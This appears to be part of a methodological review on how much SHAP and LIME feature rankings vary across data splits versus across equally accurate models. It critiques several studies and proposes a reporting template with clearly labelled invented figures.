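Few studies measure both kinds of variability with SHAP. Poiret and colleagues, who named the two kinds, studied how each changes as the number of training rows grows. Bensmail fitted 100 models on each of 100 random splits, and several other papers report figures for both kinds. None of these studies aimed to determine which kind is larger, but some of their figures allow a rough comparison.

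### Five datasets and growing samples

Poiret and colleagues used five public classification datasets. For each one, they tried 17 kinds of model and kept the three configurations with the highest Cohen's kappa, a measure of how well predictions match outcomes beyond what chance would produce. They also built a bagged model that combines the predictions of the three. The experiment then had these steps:

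1. Take the first 16 training rows, then the first 32, the first 64 and so on, up to the largest size.
2. At each size, train every model in ten-fold cross-validation.
3. Compute SHAP values for every fitted model on the same separate test set.
4. Score the agreement between each model's ten folds with the weighted cosine.
5. Average the absolute SHAP values of all the models at the largest size to form a consensus, and score each model's agreement with it at every size.
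6. Calculate the Spearman correlation between sample size and each agreement score.

The agreement between folds measures internal variability. For relative variability, they used the agreement with the consensus.

The table shows the three models for each dataset and how well they predicted the test set. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

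| Dataset | Rows | Features | Models kept | Their MCC | MCC of plain logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 18,876 | 7 | CatBoost, gradient boosting, AdaBoost | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Framingham | 4,240 | 16 | Naive Bayes, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.20 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Gaussian process, extra trees, naive Bayes | −0.07 to 0.02 | −0.32 |
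| Diabetes | 768 | 9 | Support vector machine, extra trees, Gaussian process | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Student | 100 | 30 | XGBoost, CatBoost, decision tree | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.92 |

Some of these pools are narrow. All three COMPAS models are boosting methods, and all three Framingham models assume that the features are normally distributed within each class. Logistic regression served only as a baseline, although its MCC was within 0.015 of the weakest model in the pool, or higher, on every dataset except German Credit. A pool that included it might have shown more disagreement.

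The results were as follows, with p-values corrected for multiple tests:

| Dataset | Correlation with sample size, within models | p | Correlation with sample size, between models | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.889 | < 0.001 | 0.766 | < 0.001 |
| Diabetes | 0.458 | 0.061 | 0.862 | < 0.001 |
| Framingham | 0.412 | 0.075 | 0.875 | < 0.001 |
| Student | 0.298 | 0.122 | −0.096 | 0.654 |
| German Credit | 0.080 | 0.664 | 0.334 | 0.139 |

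Poiret and colleagues describe the within-model correlations for COMPAS, Diabetes and Framingham as significant. After their own correction, however, only COMPAS still has a within-model p-value below 0.05, while three datasets have between-model p-values below 0.05.

Even the corrected p-values are probably too small, because the results behind them are not independent. Each sample contains all the smaller ones, and the fourth model combines the other three. Yet the within-model figures match a calculation that counts each model at each sample size as an independent data point, which gives 24 points for Diabetes and Framingham (four models at six sample sizes) and 32 for German Credit and Student (four models at eight).

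In the Student results, either the row count or the correlation for the bagged model's agreement with the consensus also appears to be wrong. A dataset of 100 rows allows at most four sizes (16, 32, 64 and 100), and a Spearman correlation over four sizes without ties can only be a multiple of 0.2. The reported correlation is 0.905, which is possible with eight sizes.

On the other datasets, the bagged model's agreement with the consensus also rose with sample size, with correlations from 0.486 to 1.000, but only the correlations for Diabetes and Student were significant after correction. On Framingham, German Credit and Diabetes, the bagged model's folds agreed more than those of the individual models at large sample sizes, but not always at small ones. Poiret and colleagues do not settle whether it is better to explain a bagged model or to average the explanations of its members.

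### Why the correlations don't show which kind is larger

The correlation between agreement and sample size measures how steadily agreement rises as the sample grows, not how high it is. If agreement between folds rose from 0.98 to 0.99 and agreement between models rose from 0.2 to 0.6, both correlations could be 1. The COMPAS correlations of 0.889 and 0.766 therefore don't show that changing the model altered the explanations more than changing the fold did.

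The agreement scores are also not directly comparable, because the within-model score compares one fold with another, while the between-model score compares a model with an average, which contains less noise. The experiment included no repeated SHAP runs on the same fitted model, so it gives no estimate of the explainer noise that Hwang and colleagues measured.

The consensus raises a more serious difficulty, because it includes the models that the analyst compares with it. Suppose three models have importance vectors of equal length, and the cosine between any two of them is c. The cosine between each model and the average of the three is then

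√((1 + 2c) / 3).

If the models have no features in common, c is 0, but each model's cosine with the consensus is still 0.58. If c is 0.5, that cosine is 0.82.

Agreement with the consensus can also rise because each model settles on its own explanation. Suppose that c is 0.5 at the largest sample size, and that smaller samples add noise unrelated to the importances and independent between models. The following would happen as the noise fell:

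| Cosine of a model with its own final importances | Cosine between two models | Cosine with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Poiret and colleagues conclude that larger samples lead to a single coherent explanation. Their results are also compatible with three models that each become stable but remain substantially different from one another. In that case, the correlation with sample size could still be perfect, but all of the improvement would come from a fall in noise, or internal variability. Comparing the models with one another at each sample size would distinguish these two possibilities. Their pseudocode describes such a comparison, but the correlations they report use the consensus.

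### Agreement without accuracy

The German Credit models had almost no predictive skill, with MCCs between −0.07 and 0.02, and Poiret and colleagues acknowledge that they found no suitable models for this dataset. Its results are therefore weak evidence about relative variability, because three models that all predict about as well as guessing are not near-optimal in any useful sense.

Agreement between folds on this dataset was high in very small samples, fell as the sample grew, and then rose again. Poiret and colleagues relate this pattern to earlier findings of false confidence in models that the data do not fully determine, and compare it with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability.

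Simpler explanations are possible. One is the shared noise described earlier, since any two training sets drawn from the 16 rows have 12 to 14 rows in common. Another is that a model trained on so few rows may give every test row the same prediction, which makes all its SHAP values zero. Sorting software typically returns tied features in the same arbitrary order, so two such models would appear to agree perfectly on their top five features even though neither uses any of them.

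### Where the threshold of 100 to 128 rows comes from

The best-known practical claim from this experiment is that explanations are unreliable below a certain sample size. Poiret and colleagues give that size as 128 rows in the abstract and 100 in the conclusion. They based both figures on looking at plots of agreement against sample size, without defining how much agreement is enough or testing for a point at which the curves change. The sample sizes also doubled at each step, so the experiment can't locate a threshold between 64 and 128.

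The datasets don't share a sample-size threshold. German Credit showed no clear convergence at any size, while the Student models agreed closely from the start, even though the whole dataset has only 100 rows. The threshold probably depends on how strong the signal is and how many features could carry it. Poiret and colleagues call their method a kind of power analysis, and running it on one's own data is more defensible than using their threshold.

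Using ten folds also makes the threshold too low. For an importance that behaves like an average over the training rows, the variance across ten folds is only a ninth of the variance across fresh samples of the same size as the training sets. When 128 rows are split into ten folds, each model trains on about 115 rows, so the variance across folds equals the variance across fresh samples of 9 × 115 rows, or about 1,000. If rankings agree acceptably across folds at 128 rows, rankings from two research groups' patients might not agree as well until each group has about 1,000 patients.

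### One hundred penalties on one hundred splits

Bensmail studied relative variability in more detail, using logistic regression to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. The data contain 9,186 tumour samples and 727 normal ones from The Cancer Genome Atlas, with the activity of 1,000 genes as features. Bensmail randomly split the data into training and test samples 100 times and fitted 100 models on each split, for 10,000 in total. Models on the same split differed only in C, a setting that controls how strongly training penalises large weights, with lower values giving a stronger penalty. C ranged from 0.001 to 1,000.

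Within each split, Bensmail used SHAP and LIME to explain every model's predictions for the same 200 test samples, chosen because they were hard for another model to classify. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. The SHAP calculation for logistic regression used no random sampling, so all variation in SHAP results within a split came from C. Bensmail ranked genes by the size of their average signed value, so positive and negative values could cancel, unlike in standard SHAP rankings.

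A clustering algorithm divided the models on each split into strongly and weakly penalised groups. The groups' mean accuracies differed by 0.21 percentage points, and models from different groups made the same prediction about 99% of the time. With LIME, the average cosine similarity between two explanations was 0.948 within the strongly penalised group, 0.883 within the weakly penalised group and 0.830 between the groups.

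The SHAP results were similar. Two models from the same group shared 46 to 48 of their top 50 genes. The average explanations at the two ends of the range had a Jaccard index of 0.537, which corresponds to about 35 shared genes.

Whether the strongly and weakly penalised models count as equally good depends on the tolerance. Bensmail allows a difference of one percentage point in accuracy, and the gap of 0.21 points is well within that. But the average error rate was only 1.6%, so the gap is about an eighth of the errors, and the strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. An analyst who set a tight relative tolerance on errors would exclude many of the weakly penalised models.

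The explanation changed gradually with C. The experiment covered six powers of ten, and most of the change in SHAP occurred over a little more than two of them, centred on C = 0.023. Analysts can easily cross this range without noticing. Logistic regression in the widely used library scikit-learn has a default C of 1, which fell in the weakly penalised group on every split, and scikit-learn's automatic search for C covers both groups.

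Correlation between genes is a likely cause, because changing the penalty changes how a model divides weight among genes that carry similar information. When Bensmail compressed the 1,000 genes into 50 or 100 uncorrelated components, the average cosine between explanations rose from 0.932 to above 0.99. Compression also discards much of the data, so Bensmail does not treat the increase as proof that correlation is the cause.

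### How the choice of penalty interacts with the split

The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 of the strongly penalised group's average LIME explanation in 73 of the 100 splits, but was never in the top 50 for the weakly penalised group. Switching groups on the same split therefore changes whether HMGCS2 is in the top 50 for 73% of splits. The probability of such a change between two different splits is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%, if we stay within the strongly penalised group.

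The gene CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits with the most strongly penalised models and in 87 with the most weakly penalised. Switching between these two groups of models therefore moves CCK into or out of the top 50 in 85% to 89% of splits. Among the weakly penalised models, changing the split does so in 23% of comparisons. The group has a larger effect than the split for both genes, but they are among the genes that differed most between the groups. With SHAP, 21 genes were in the top 50 in at least 70% of splits across the whole range of C.

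Some settings fell in different groups on different splits. C = 0.1 was in the strongly penalised group in 26 splits and the weakly penalised group in 74. In a crossed design, this is an interaction, because the effect of choosing C = 0.1 depends on the training data. The interaction may be weak, because a model near the middle of a gradual change can switch groups even if its explanation has barely changed. The midpoint of the gradual change lay between C = 0.051 and 0.067 in the middle half of splits with LIME, but the clustering algorithm's dividing line moved much more, from 0.040 to 0.248.

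Bensmail fitted every value of C on every split but did not report how similar the explanations were for the same C on different splits. Two other averages give some indication. Within a split, the average cosine similarity over all values of C was about 0.94 with SHAP and 0.87 with LIME. A smaller control run pooled 20 values of C on 20 splits, so 95% of the pairs came from different splits, and the average was 0.75.

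The total disagreement in the control run was therefore about 0.25. Changing the penalty C within a split accounts for 0.06 of this using the SHAP figure, or 0.13 using the LIME figure, which leaves 0.19 or 0.12 for the change of split. So changing the split altered the whole explanation about as much as changing C did, or considerably more. However, each split also had its own test samples and background data, which can change an average of signed values even when the model stays the same.

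Other ways of producing near-optimal models gave different amounts of relative variability on the same data. For each split, Bensmail trained 100 boosted ensembles that differed only in their random seed. The average cosine similarity between their SHAP explanations was 0.984, compared with 0.857 for neural networks that differed only in their seed. Most of the networks' explanations were closely aligned, but on most splits a few pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

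### How averaging hides the choice of models

Bensmail tested the practice of publishing averaged rankings by simulating 50 researchers. Each researcher drew ten splits, fitted models with ten values of C on each split, and averaged the LIME explanations. Each did this once with values of C centred on 0.01 and again, on the same splits, with values centred on 10.

The two top-ten lists shared 6.8 genes on average. Without 25 genes that ranked highly for almost any C, which a researcher might regard as already known, the new top-ten lists shared only 2.4. The mean accuracies differed by 0.06 percentage points. Averaging over splits reduced the effect of the data, but the published genes still depended on which penalties the researcher tried.

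The averaged list also did not match any single model's list. Among models fitted with C from 0.01 to 10, the closest model's list contained 41 of the averaged list's 50 genes with LIME and 42 with SHAP. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the averaged list combined genes typical of both groups more fully than any model they had trained.

### Other studies with both measurements

In the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief, the top-5 Jaccard index between retrainings was high for the two tree ensembles but only 0.38 for the weakest neural network. Between different models it averaged 0.44, even though averaging over retrainings should have made the models look more alike. This suggests that, for the tree ensembles, the choice of model affected the top five features more than the split did. For the neural network, retraining alone caused at least as much disagreement as changing the model.

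But the six models differed in accuracy. The random forest and gradient boosting reached 86.8% and 86.7%, while the others ranged from 83.3% to 85.0%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, only the two tree ensembles are near-optimal. Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination country, while the tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on the shipment's quantity, price, weight and value. Much of the disagreement is therefore between more accurate and less accurate models, and the average of 0.44 may overstate relative variability.

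The two measurements are easier to compare in the breast cancer experiment by Caraker and colleagues, because it used XGBoost and the same definition of instability throughout. Changing only the seed made more feature pairs unstable than changing only the training rows. The most unstable pairs were features that measure nearly the same thing. The worst perimeter and worst area of a patient's cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48% over 50 models, and mean radius and mean perimeter had a flip rate of 28%.

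Caraker and colleagues call any published order of such features an artefact of the training seed. That description fits the first pair. For the second pair, one order appeared in at least 72% of the models, so the seed affects the order but does not fully determine it.

Gan and colleagues made both comparisons over 100 random splits of many datasets and found low agreement within and between methods. They found no general association between a method's accuracy and the stability of its feature ranking. On one genetic dataset, shuffling features in a random forest gave an average overlap above 0.9 between splits, while all the other methods scored below 0.3. The methods also differ in how they measure importance, so the results don't isolate how much rankings vary across models compared with across splits.

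The coral study *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* is an extreme case, with 90,579 features for 13 samples. It selected 1,300 features by how strongly they affected a neural network's internal outputs, rather than by SHAP. When only the training seed changed, the selected features were no more consistent than random ones. A model trained on randomly chosen features had an AUC of 0.902, compared with 0.904 for the selected ones. Because so many features were interchangeable, the data did little to determine which ones were selected.

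### Which source was larger

The table lists the most comparable figures. Higher numbers mean more disagreement, except in the Jaccard index rows, where they mean more agreement.

| Study | Measure | Data changed | Model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caraker and colleagues, simulated data | Share of variation in importance | 37.6% | 40.6% |
| Caraker and colleagues, breast cancer | Unstable pairs out of 435 | 45 | 67 |
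| Balfaqih and Arief, tree ensembles | Top-5 Jaccard index | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.44 over all models |
| Balfaqih and Arief, weakest neural network | Top-5 Jaccard index | 0.38 | 0.44 over all models |
| Bensmail, HMGCS2 | Chance of entering or leaving the top 50 | 39% | 73% |

Changing the model had the larger effect in three cases: the breast cancer data, the top features of the tree ensembles, and selected cancer genes. In all three, the models predicted well and the data had hundreds or thousands of rows for at most 1,000 features. The breast cancer and cancer-gene datasets also contain many correlated features, so a model can rely on one instead of another and predict almost as well.

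Changing the data had the larger effect in the leukaemia studies by Klau and colleagues, which ranked thousands of genes using data from a few hundred patients. The 20 refits of the radiation-resistance workflow also suggest that changing the data matters more. The average cosine similarity between their signed SHAP explanations was only 0.018, although tuning and training randomness may also have contributed to this low similarity.

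The resampling design explains part of this contrast. Klau and colleagues compared separate halves of the data, whereas the training sets in the breast cancer and freight comparisons shared about 80% of their rows. If an importance behaves like an average, its variance across training sets with that much overlap is only about a fifth of its variance across independent samples of the same size. With new patients or shipments, the effect of the data in those two studies could match or exceed that of the model. The simulation by Caraker and colleagues avoided this bias by generating a new dataset each time, and it found the two sources of variation nearly equal at 5,000 rows and a correlation of 0.9.

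Adding rows to such a simulation should reduce the variation in rankings that comes from the data, but the variation that comes from the choice of model would persist if the tolerance for near-optimal models stayed fixed. The choice of model is therefore likely to be the larger source of variation in a study with many thousands of rows and strongly correlated features. In a study with a few hundred patients and thousands of genes, the choice of patients is likely to matter more.

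## Should the two be reported separately, and what should a report contain?

The larger source of variation differs between datasets, so readers can't identify it from a single agreement score. Separate figures for internal and relative variability would show which is larger, but they take more computation and have their own weaknesses.

### The case for separate figures

Internal and relative variability are relevant to different questions. A hospital that retrains its model every year wants to know whether the ranking will hold for new patients. A researcher who reads the ranking as a finding about a disease also needs to know whether another accurate model would have produced the same ranking.

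Caraker and colleagues make a related distinction between explaining what one model learned and explaining what a class of models learns. Their example is a lender whose data include income and debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85. Retraining with a new seed could change which of the two ranks first, and so change the main reason given to a rejected applicant. They call that reason a coin flip, but it would still be accurate for the model that made the decision. An applicant who asks why this model rejected her needs an explanation with little explainer noise, and other near-optimal models don't affect the answer.

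The two kinds of variability also call for different remedies. Klau recommends larger samples to reduce sampling uncertainty. For uncertainty about the choice of analysis, Klau recommends studies that compare methods on benchmark data, and registering the analysis plan in advance. In the two-feature example, more data made the fitted weights steadier but did not change the near-optimal range at a fixed ε. A hospital that saw only a combined figure might spend years collecting patient data without reducing the disagreement between models.

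Reducing relative variability means justifying or restricting the choice of model, for instance by leaving out a feature that costs more to measure. Bensmail warns that in exploratory research a restriction can predetermine the result. If a researcher drops one of two correlated genes before training, that choice determines which gene is reported in the literature.

Some remedies reduce both kinds of variability. A stronger ridge penalty, for example, makes the weights steadier across folds and also narrows the set of near-optimal models. Separate figures show which remedy to try first, but that remedy may affect both kinds of variability.

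A ranking can also score well on one measure and badly on the other. In the hip-fracture study, platelet count was in the top five on most folds with XGBoost, but much less often with the random forest. The leukaemia data had the opposite pattern. Rankings from forests with different settings agreed well on the same half of the patients, but rankings from the same settings barely agreed across halves.

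Finally, nobody can trace a single average back to its source. The table shows two invented studies, each with five models on five folds:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Kendall's τ, study 1 | Kendall's τ, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different fold | 50 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Same fold, different model | 50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Both different | 200 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| All pairs | 300 | 0.645 | 0.645 |

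The overall averages are identical, but more data would probably help only in study 2.

Statisticians face the same problem when they report the results of many possible analyses of one dataset. Klau compares several formats, including the specification curve, which plots every estimate in order of size and marks underneath which analytical choices produced it. The plot has room for only a limited number of analyses. For SHAP, an analyst can similarly let readers trace each ranking to its model and fold by publishing the ranking of every model on every fold.

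### The case against

Some readers need only the total uncertainty. A laboratory deciding whether to spend a year on one gene wants to know how likely the gene is to still be important if another team studies other patients with another good model. A Rashomon importance distribution combines both sources of uncertainty, and Donnelly and colleagues argue that a trustworthy measure of importance has to account for both.

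An analyst can calculate the total from the separate results, but not the reverse. But that doesn't show that the laboratory would decide better with the separate results. They are also harder to estimate, because with five folds the estimated effect of the data rests on five overlapping training sets, however many models the analyst fits. And if rankings agree closely even when both the model and the fold differ, both kinds of variability must be low in that design, so the total is enough.

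A more basic objection is that the Rashomon set changes with the data, as Donnelly and colleagues found when they resampled a simulated dataset. A different sample of training rows could therefore give a different figure for relative variability.

Reporting relative variability for every fold, along with the models that qualified on each, shows this dependence. This is only a partial answer because the folds' training sets overlap, so the figures could be similar on every fold and still be quite different for new patients. Recomputing the Rashomon set on bootstrap samples is a better test, but few model classes allow it. The objection also rules out statements such as "80% of the instability comes from the model", unless the analyst reports the interaction separately.

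Averaging seems to avoid the problem. DASH rankings were more stable than those of single tuned models, and rankings from bagged models often agreed better across folds. If an averaged ranking hardly changes, readers may not care how much the individual models disagree.

However, stability alone is a poor reason to prefer one explanation. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that a random forest's rankings were about as stable as DASH's (0.922 and 0.925). But the forest scored 0.005 on a test of how its explanations responded to removing features, compared with 0.143 for DASH. They conclude that the forest was stable because it spread importance across features, not because it measured each feature's effect accurately.

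### What an averaged ranking represents

When Bensmail's simulated researchers (described earlier) averaged over penalties from C = 0.01 (strong) to C = 10 (weak), the LIME explanation of the closest single model contained 41 of the 50 published genes. The averaged list therefore mostly matched the explanation of one real model, but not one that the researcher had chosen. That model typically had C = 0.0215, while the middle of the researcher's grid was 0.316.

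To find out what determined the closest model, Bensmail moved the grid to seven positions and simulated 50 researchers at each. Five of the positions are shown here:

| Centre of the grid | C of the closest model (median) | Share recovered of 11 genes specific to the strongest penalties | Share recovered of 4 genes specific to weak penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
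| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

Across all 350 researchers, the centre of each researcher's grid and the C of the closest model had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The gene HMGCS2, which was usually in the top 50 for strongly penalised models, was missing from all 50 lists when the grid ran from C = 0.01 to 10. Only one of the ten values on that grid was in the range where the 11 strong-penalty genes were most prominent.

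Bensmail also measured how fully each list combined the two groups of genes. The measure was the lower of two percentages, the list's coverage of 18 genes typical of strong penalties and its coverage of 4 genes typical of weak ones. The median was 67% (12 of the 18 genes) for the published lists and 56% (10 of the 18) for the best model each researcher had fitted. The new combinations that 43 of the 50 researchers published were therefore only slightly fuller than those in their fitted models, and no one had tested the accuracy of a model with the published combination of genes.

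The simulation averaged signed values, which can cancel out, whereas a standard SHAP ranking averages absolute values. This choice made a difference in the radiation-resistance workflow, where the closest refit contained 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list with absolute values but only 15 with signed values. Bensmail did not repeat the grid simulation with absolute values.

Selecting genes by how often they recur still depends on the grid. When the same researchers kept every gene that ranked in the top 50 in at least 30% of their models, they recovered 46% of the 11 strong-penalty genes, compared with 36% for an averaged list of the same length. At a threshold of 70%, they recovered none. A gene that ranks highly only for the strongest penalties can't reach 70% when those penalties make up a tenth of the grid.

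Bensmail accepts averaging when the models share one explanation, but objects when the researcher does not disclose which models went into the average. That seems right. An averaged ranking is a good summary of a pool that the analyst can justify, but relative variability still matters because another defensible pool may give a different stable average. Bensmail's proposed check takes little effort. The analyst reports the grid and states how much of the published list the closest single model contains.

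### Partial orders

Instead of averaging conflicting rankings, an analyst can publish only the comparisons on which the models agree. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose this for the features behind a single prediction. They place feature i below feature j only if

|φᵢ(f)| ≤ |φⱼ(f)| for every model f in the Rashomon set.

If two models disagree about which of two features is more important, the pair stays unordered. The result is a partial order, which analysts can draw as a diagram with arrows from more important features to less important ones. Laberge and colleagues also leave out any feature whose SHAP value is positive in some near-optimal models and negative in others.

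They illustrate the method with simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ have identical roles, x₃ has a smaller effect and x₄ has none. They trained five neural networks, whose typical test errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, which is small compared with the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91. For one prediction, the SHAP values of the averaged network were 4.65 for x₂, 3.90 for x₁, 2.23 for x₃ and −0.15 for x₄. Averaging the ranks also put x₂ first. But x₁ and x₂ had the same true effect on this prediction, and the one network that ranked x₁ first had the second-lowest error of the five. The partial order places x₁ and x₂ above x₃ without ranking one above the other, and drops x₄.

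To check whether a comparison holds across a whole Rashomon set, the analyst finds the near-optimal model least favourable to that comparison. For linear regression with squared error, a formula gives this model exactly. In the two-feature example with ε = 0.005, the least favourable model for "x₁ ranks above x₂" is at t = −0.3. It reverses the order, so the analyst leaves the pair unordered. If ε is below 0.0008, no near-optimal model reverses the order and the analyst keeps the comparison.

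For random forests, Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest made from at least m of them. To find the lowest possible SHAP value, they averaged the m lowest values among the trees. On income data, they allowed an error rate of up to 17%, about three percentage points above the best, which gave m = 798. About 54% of the possible statements about signs and order held in every forest. Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so they are a narrow sample of near-optimal models, and fewer statements would probably hold across a wider one.

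Laberge and colleagues prove that the partial order never contradicts the two common kinds of average. If feature i ranks below feature j in the partial order, it also ranks below j when the analyst averages the ranks or explains the averaged model, provided that all the averaged models are in the Rashomon set. The partial order therefore keeps only the comparisons from the averaged ranking that hold in every good model.

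The same idea works for rankings by mean absolute SHAP value if the analyst averages the models' importances, but it can fail if the analyst explains the averaged model instead. Suppose feature j has a SHAP value of 3 in one model and −3 in another on every row, while feature i has 2 in both. Feature j ranks first in each model, but its values cancel in the averaged model, where i ranks first. This is one reason explaining a bagged model can give a different result from averaging its members' explanations. Poiret and colleagues left open which of the two to do.

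Laberge and colleagues keep a comparison between two features only if every model agrees on it, so a single model out of 1,000 can remove it. They defend this strict rule by arguing that the dissenting model is as acceptable as the others by the analyst's own standard. They also need unanimity to keep the order consistent. If A ranks above B in 90% of models and B ranks above C in 90%, A may rank above C in only 80%, so a 90% rule could keep the first two comparisons and drop the one that follows from them.

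The reply is weaker when it is uncertain which models belong in the set. A model may qualify through luck on the test rows and then remove a sound comparison because it orders the two features differently. A small candidate pool causes the opposite error, because comparisons survive when the analyst never fitted a model that would contradict them. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the share of surviving statements against ε and choosing a value where a slightly larger ε would not remove many more. They acknowledge that the right ε remains unclear.

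Caraker and colleagues offer a less strict test for a pair of features. The analyst trains M models, at least five, and calculates

Z = |average difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M).

They call the pair unstable if Z is below 1.96. But Z grows with the number of models, even if the models disagree just as often. Suppose the average difference is half a standard deviation and the differences are normally distributed, so that 31% of models reverse the order. Z would be about 1.1 with five models and 2.5 with 25. The test therefore checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. To show how often models disagree, the analyst should report the share that reverse the order, which is 31% in this example.

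### A report template

The template below describes an invented study that predicts hospital readmission. All the figures are made up.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Sample | 3,000 patients, 12 features |
| Evaluation rows | 600 patients set aside, the same for every model |
| Folds and repeats | Five folds of the other 2,400 patients; three training seeds per model and fold |
| Procedure | Settings tuned once, then frozen; missing values replaced by training medians |
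| Background data | 200 of the 2,400 patients, the same for every model |
| Output explained | Predicted probability |
| Candidate pool | Four settings each of logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting |
| Loss and ε | Brier score averaged over folds; ε = 0.003, the smallest difference that the hospital considers relevant |
| Near-optimal models | One of each kind; the random forest narrowly missed the limit on fold 4 |
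| Explainer noise | τ = 0.99 between reruns on the same fitted model |
| Training randomness | τ = 0.98 (logistic regression), 0.95 (forest), 0.95 (boosting) between seeds |
| Chance level of Kendall's τ | 0 for unrelated rankings; 0.54 across five folds if all features are equally important |
| Chance level of top-3 overlap | 0.25 for unrelated lists |
| Internal variability, τ per model | 0.94 (logistic regression), 0.88 (forest), 0.82 (boosting) |
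| Internal variability, top-3 overlap per model | 1.00, 0.87, 0.80 |
| Relative variability, τ per fold | 0.62, 0.58, 0.66, 0.56, 0.64 |
| Relative variability, top-3 overlap per fold | 0.56, 0.44, 0.56, 0.44, 0.56 |
| Model and fold both different | τ = 0.57 |
| Bootstrap check | τ = 0.78 for the same model on different bootstrap samples |
| Comparisons that always hold | 41 of 66 pairs of features have the same order in all 15 rankings from the first seed |

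The average τ is 0.88 for the same model on different folds and 0.61 for different models on the same fold. By the subtraction described earlier, the total disagreement of 0.43 is 0.31 from the model, 0.04 from the fold, and 0.08 from their interaction and noise. Changing the seed alone produces a disagreement of 0.04, so about half of the 0.08 may be noise.

Variation across folds understates how much the rankings would change with new patients, so the template includes a bootstrap check. The disagreement between bootstrap samples is 0.22, still well below the 0.39 between models trained on the same fold. The hospital should therefore find out which features the models rank differently, and whether it has a reason to prefer one model, before collecting data from more patients.

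The scores don't identify those features, so the report also needs each feature's highest and lowest rank across models and across folds. If it includes an averaged ranking, it should also list the averaged models and give the share of the ranking's top features that are also top features in the closest single model.

Few papers have room for all this in the main text, but one sentence can give the central result: "Each model's feature ranking was similar across five folds (τ = 0.82 to 0.94), but the rankings of three equally accurate models differed more from one another (τ = 0.56 to 0.66)." The full table can go in a supplement.

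### Which claims each combination supports

No accepted threshold separates low from high variability, so analysts should set one before seeing the results, based on how they will use the ranking. The table applies when explainer noise is low and the candidate pool contains more than one kind of model.

| Internal | Relative | Claims about one deployed model | Claims about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
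| Low | Low | It ranks the features in this order, and a retrained version or an equally accurate replacement will probably do the same | Accurate models of the kinds tested rank the features in this order |
| Low | High | It ranks the features in this order, and a retrained version probably will too, but an equally accurate replacement may not | Only the comparisons shared by all the near-optimal models have support |
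| High | Low | It ranks the features in this order now, but retraining may change the order | The tested models agree on this sample, but another sample may give a different order |
| High | High | It ranks the features in this order now, but retraining or replacement may change the order | Only comparisons that hold across both models and folds have support, and there may be few |

In every row, the ranking is a valid description of the deployed model on the stated evaluation rows and background data. High variability only limits how long that description will remain true and how far it applies to other models.

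Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable rankings of correlated features are among the "known and foreseeable circumstances" that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose. The provision concerns circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so their argument is more convincing for a lender that uses rankings to check for discrimination than for a company that uses them to debug a model.

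Claims about the data need more caution even when both kinds of variability are low, because all the models may have the same flaw, such as relying on a treatment that doctors gave only after the outcome was known. When internal variability is high, agreement between models is not reassuring, because their rankings may reflect the same noise.

These claims apply only to data from the same source. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) compares explanations across several years of field trials. For 2024, the cosine similarity was 0.811 for main effects but 0.271 for interactions between genotype and environment. When the researchers averaged over five XGBoost seeds, main effects had the higher similarity for each target year from 2020 to 2024, but interactions had the higher similarity for 2019. The paper does not identify why the explanations differ between years. An analyst with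 a single year of trials could find low variability across both folds and models and still publish a ranking that does not hold the following season.
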